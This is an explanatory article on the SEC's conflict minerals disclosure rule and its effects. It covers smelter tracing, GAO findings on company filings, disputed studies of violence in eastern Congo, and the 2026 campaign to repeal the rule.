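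In 2017 the staff went further and said they would not recommend action against companies that left out due diligence. The SEC's acting chairman had reasoned that the due diligence requirements were mainly there to support the label that the court had struck down, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *SEC Issues Statements Following Recent Conflict Minerals Decision*. The staff's position doesn't bind the commissioners, who could still enforce the whole rule. But in *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 2, 2025*, lawyers at the firm Skadden described the rule as being at a "practical standstill" (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2025), and Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1 2026* reported no notable change a year later. Companies still have to make the inquiry and file the form.

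### Why tracing runs through the smelter

A smelter extracts metal from ore that may come from many mines. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) explains that melting destroys the mineral and chemical features that could reveal the ore's origin. If a smelter mixes one tonne of tin ore from a militia's mine with 99 tonnes from other mines, no laboratory can tell a laptop maker which solder contains the militia's tin.

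The smelter is also where the supply chain is narrowest. A Congolese official estimated that the country has 4,000 to 5,000 mines producing the four minerals, and a manufacturer may have about 1,000 suppliers across many tiers. Only a limited number of smelters and refiners process the minerals in between, so GAO calls these plants a "choke point". Checking what a smelter buys is much easier than tracing every component back to a mine.

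Companies use questionnaires to find out which smelters their suppliers depend on. They then check whether those smelters have passed an audit of their purchasing, usually by the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body. Between the mine and the smelter, local schemes put approved ore in bags with identifying tags. A smelter audit therefore depends partly on somebody at a remote mine tagging the bags correctly.

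A laptop maker whose smelter has passed an audit may still not learn which countries the ore came from. Smelters consider this commercially sensitive, so some audit programmes give buyers only a risk category, and others publish one combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit. Here the smelter has the information and withholds it, which is a different problem from a smuggler mixing ore from two mines and leaving no record to disclose.

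### More reporting, and what companies learned

The rule created a large body of public reports where almost none had existed. The number of companies filing fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, and rose slightly to 1,017 in 2023. SEC officials attribute the decline partly to mergers and to companies leaving the stock market. People in the industry told GAO that some companies may also have stopped filing because they didn't expect a penalty. GAO's 2024 report was the last that Congress had required, so its series ends with the 2023 filings.

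GAO studied a random sample of 100 filings from 2023 and estimated that 63% of companies reached a preliminary view of where their minerals came from, up from 49% in 2015. But it estimated that 62% of the companies that then did due diligence could not determine the source. Each estimate could be wrong by up to ten percentage points. The table converts the percentages into numbers of companies.

| What companies reported in 2023 | Out of every 100 that filed |
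|---|---|
| Made a country-of-origin inquiry | 97 |
| Reached a preliminary view of origin | 63 |
| Did due diligence | 94 |
| Could not determine the origin after due diligence | About 58 |
| Could determine whether their minerals had benefited armed groups | About 14 |

If 63 companies had a preliminary view, 37 did not. Yet 58 could not determine the origin at the end, so at least 21 must have formed a view and then failed to confirm it. This can happen because suppliers often answer the questionnaire for everything they sell, not just the parts that a particular customer buys. A laptop maker may learn that its supplier uses a smelter that buys Congolese ore, which is enough for a preliminary view, but never find out whether that smelter's tin is in its laptops. Some suppliers also don't reply at all, and 42% of the companies that sent questionnaires reported getting back fewer than they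 had sent.

Every company that said it could tell whether its minerals had benefited armed groups reported that they had not. These companies may well be the most careful buyers. But a company that suspects its minerals did benefit armed groups has little reason to investigate until it is certain, because it can lawfully report that it doesn't know.

Companies have learned more about their smelters than about their mines. Baik and colleagues counted the smelters in companies' filings from 2014 to 2018 and found that the share with a conflict-free certificate gradually rose. Once a smelter got a certificate, more companies bought from it, directly or through suppliers. Companies also moved further towards certified smelters when more people downloaded their filings. This is consistent with public attention changing behaviour, although companies whose filings are widely read may also face other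 kinds of pressure.

Some smelters have since left the audit programmes. They argue that many of their direct customers are not subject to the SEC rule, and one person in the industry told GAO that buyers may now be pressing smelters less. Large manufacturers can threaten to take their business elsewhere, but small ones several tiers away in the supply chain have little influence.

### Did violence fall?

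GAO divided eastern Congo into 90 territories and cities and recorded whether each had a battle, explosion or attack on civilians in each month from July 2004 to December 2022. It classed a place as strongly affected by the law if Congo's president had banned mining there in September 2010 or if a US government map showed mines there in conflict zones. It then compared how violence changed after July 2010 in these places and in the others. GAO accounted for lasting differences between places, events such as elections that affected them all, mineral prices, rainfall and recent fighting nearby.

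GAO found no evidence that violence had fallen in the affected places. Where there was an average number of small gold mines, the law was associated with a 69% increase in the chance of at least one violent event in a given month. A place that would otherwise have seen violence in two months of the year would see it in between three and four. The chance of a battle roughly doubled. GAO found no such increase around small tantalum, tin and tungsten mines. A separate comparison of eight neighbouring countries with similar poor countries found no change in violence that could be linked to the law.

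The SEC objected that GAO was inferring causes from flawed statistics and was blaming the SEC's rule for the effects of the Act. GAO added more checks, which left the main findings much the same, and reworded its conclusions to describe an association. But the SEC's second objection is partly right. GAO started its comparison in July 2010 because people reacted long before the first filings. Congo's president banned small-scale mining in the east for about six months, and in 2011 two coalitions of electronics companies stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their minerals were unconnected to the conflict. GAO's estimate includes the effects of both decisions, so it cannot isolate the effect of the reports that companies have filed since 2014.

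### Why the fighting moved towards gold

Gold is worth far more per gram than tin ore, so a smuggler can carry a valuable amount in a pocket. Miners can also easily separate the gold from the surrounding rock and melt it. Tantalum, tin and tungsten leave the mine with some of that rock attached, which can help identify the source.

The rule also has less influence over buyers of Congolese gold, because most of the gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, where the rule doesn't apply. Exporting it legally is also expensive. The campaign group IMPACT estimated in 2021 that legal export cost 12% or 19% of the value of small-scale gold, depending on the province, although the official export tax was only 3.5%. Traders can avoid most of that cost by smuggling the gold through a neighbouring country, usually on its way to Dubai.

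An armed group that lost income from a tin mine therefore had a good reason to fight for a gold mine. This is some of the best evidence for the visibility explanation, because trade that was easier to trace was checked more, while fighting spread around the mineral that was hardest to trace. But gold's high price and the buyers the rule didn't cover would have attracted armed groups even if gold had been easier to trace.

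### Why researchers disagree

Most of the research that GAO reviewed found that the law made violence worse. In a 2017 study of the years before 2013, Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim found that armed groups became more likely to loot and attack civilians. They suggest that groups driven away from the mines replaced their lost income by robbing people. In 2018, Nik Stoop and two colleagues found more battles, looting and attacks on civilians in territories with an average number of gold mines.

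The law may have harmed miners as well. In a 2023 study, Jeffrey Bloem found that the probability of conflict roughly doubled through 2016, and that the number of workers at the tantalum, tin and tungsten mines in the data fell by 42% to 51%. Miners who lost their jobs had more reason to join an armed group.

Baik and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They found that conflicts in the mining areas of countries covered by the law fell by about 35% relative to other regions. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each 55 kilometres across at the equator, and counted conflicts from 2010 to 2019. They then compared mining areas with other areas, covered countries with the rest of Africa, and the years before and after filing began. A fall in violence in Congo's mining areas therefore counted only if it exceeded the fall elsewhere.

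| Study | Years in the data | When the "after" period begins | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | July 2010 | More looting and attacks on civilians |
| Bloem | 2004–2016 | July 2010 | Probability of conflict roughly doubled |
| GAO | 2004–2022 | July 2010 | No fall in violence; spread around gold mines |
| Baik and colleagues | 2010–2019 | 2015 | About 35% fewer conflicts in mining areas |

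Much of the disagreement may come from the starting dates. Suppose a mining area had 10 violent events a year before the law, 20 a year from 2011 to 2014, when buyers left and miners lost their jobs, and 13 a year from 2015. Violence from 2015 would be 30% higher than before the law but 35% lower than in 2011 to 2014, so the law could look harmful or helpful depending on which period was used for comparison.

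Baik and colleagues chose the later date to measure the effect of disclosure itself. Most companies could not trace their minerals in the first year of filing, and the US government didn't finish a worldwide list of smelters until the second half of 2014. GAO replied that a study with no data from before the Act compares one affected period with another. It also complained that the 35% figure doesn't separate Congo from its neighbours. Both criticisms are fair, but GAO's own method produces one average for 2010 to 2022, which could hide an improvement after the early disruption.

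Baik and colleagues also base their main estimate on the locations of large industrial mines, but armed groups interfere more with small ones. When the researchers looked only at small mines in eastern Congo, they found a significant fall in conflict after 2014 where tantalum, tin and tungsten mines were common, and weak evidence of a rise where gold mines were common. These results are much closer to those of the other studies. The early boycott and mining ban probably did serious harm, and later tracing may have made some mines safer while fighting moved towards gold mines.

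### Conditions at the mines

The studies of violence don't settle whether tracing helped the people who work in the mines, because a province can become more violent while its tin mines become safer. In research published in 2020, researchers surveyed households near tantalum, tin and tungsten mines. According to GAO, households where a tagging scheme operated reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers and more visits by government mining officials, but they did not report feeling more secure.

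The International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research group, visited 829 mines between January 2021 and April 2023. Armed groups, army units or armed criminals were interfering at 55% of the gold mines and 35% of the tantalum, tin and tungsten mines, whose minerals are easier to trace. The gap is consistent with tracing having helped, but doesn't prove it, because gold would attract more armed men anyway. Even the 35% rate is a poor result after a decade of tagging.

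Tags fail partly because inspectors rarely visit the mines. Government teams visited only about two-thirds of Congo's small mines between 2017 and 2021, even though a mine with the top rating needs a new certificate every year. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used scheme had let people tag ore from unapproved mines, some occupied by armed groups, as if it came from approved ones. A smelter could therefore buy that ore and still pass an honest audit of its paperwork.

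The problem has continued. In June 2026 Global Witness traced more than 2,000 tonnes of smuggled coltan, a tantalum ore, from Rubaya in eastern Congo into world markets and consumer products (allAfrica, *Who Buys Rwanda's Smuggled Coltan?*, 2026). Rubaya's mines produce 15% of the world's tantalum. Outsiders could follow the trade in detail, but the armed group in control did not need their approval to keep selling.

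Even perfect tracing would leave armed groups with other income, because they also tax crops and households, run roadblocks and kidnap people for ransom. UN investigators found that M23, a rebel group that Rwanda supports, earned an average of $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods across one border crossing. Experts told GAO that they did not expect the SEC's rule alone to reduce violence much, because ethnic tension, weak government and interference by neighbouring countries also drive the conflict. The war's continuation is therefore weak evidence that tracing had no effect at the mines.

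### The campaign to end the rule

Republicans in Congress have used the evidence on violence to argue for repeal. A bill to remove the requirements, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 7085* (2026), passed a House committee by 30 votes to 24 in January 2026. It was still waiting for a vote of the full House in June, according to *119-hr7085* (2026) on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. In a letter that month, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the rule without waiting for a new law.

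The letter puts the cost to companies at $709 million and six million staff hours. That estimate dates from 2015, when companies were still setting up their tracing systems and the SEC had not yet relaxed the due diligence requirement, so it is a poor guide to the cost in 2026. The letter cites GAO and Parker and Vadheim but none of the research that found benefits.

It also argues that the rule drives American firms out of central Africa and leaves the minerals to China. Some buyers did leave after 2010, and the resulting loss of work is among the best-supported harms of the law. But the rule doesn't stop all trade. *Congo Minerals Flow as US Presses Rwanda* (Diarra, 2026) reports that deals for Congolese copper and tin were reaching US buyers by early December 2026, while the rule was still in force. The US government had also sanctioned Rwanda's defence ministry by then. State Department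 officials had told GAO that M23 would fail without Rwanda's support, so sanctions may put more pressure on the group than questionnaires to electronics suppliers can.

Under the Act, the president can end the disclosure requirement once armed groups no longer benefit from the mineral trade. The smuggling from Rubaya would make that hard to claim. A temporary waiver would be easier to justify, because the president would only have to decide that it served national security.
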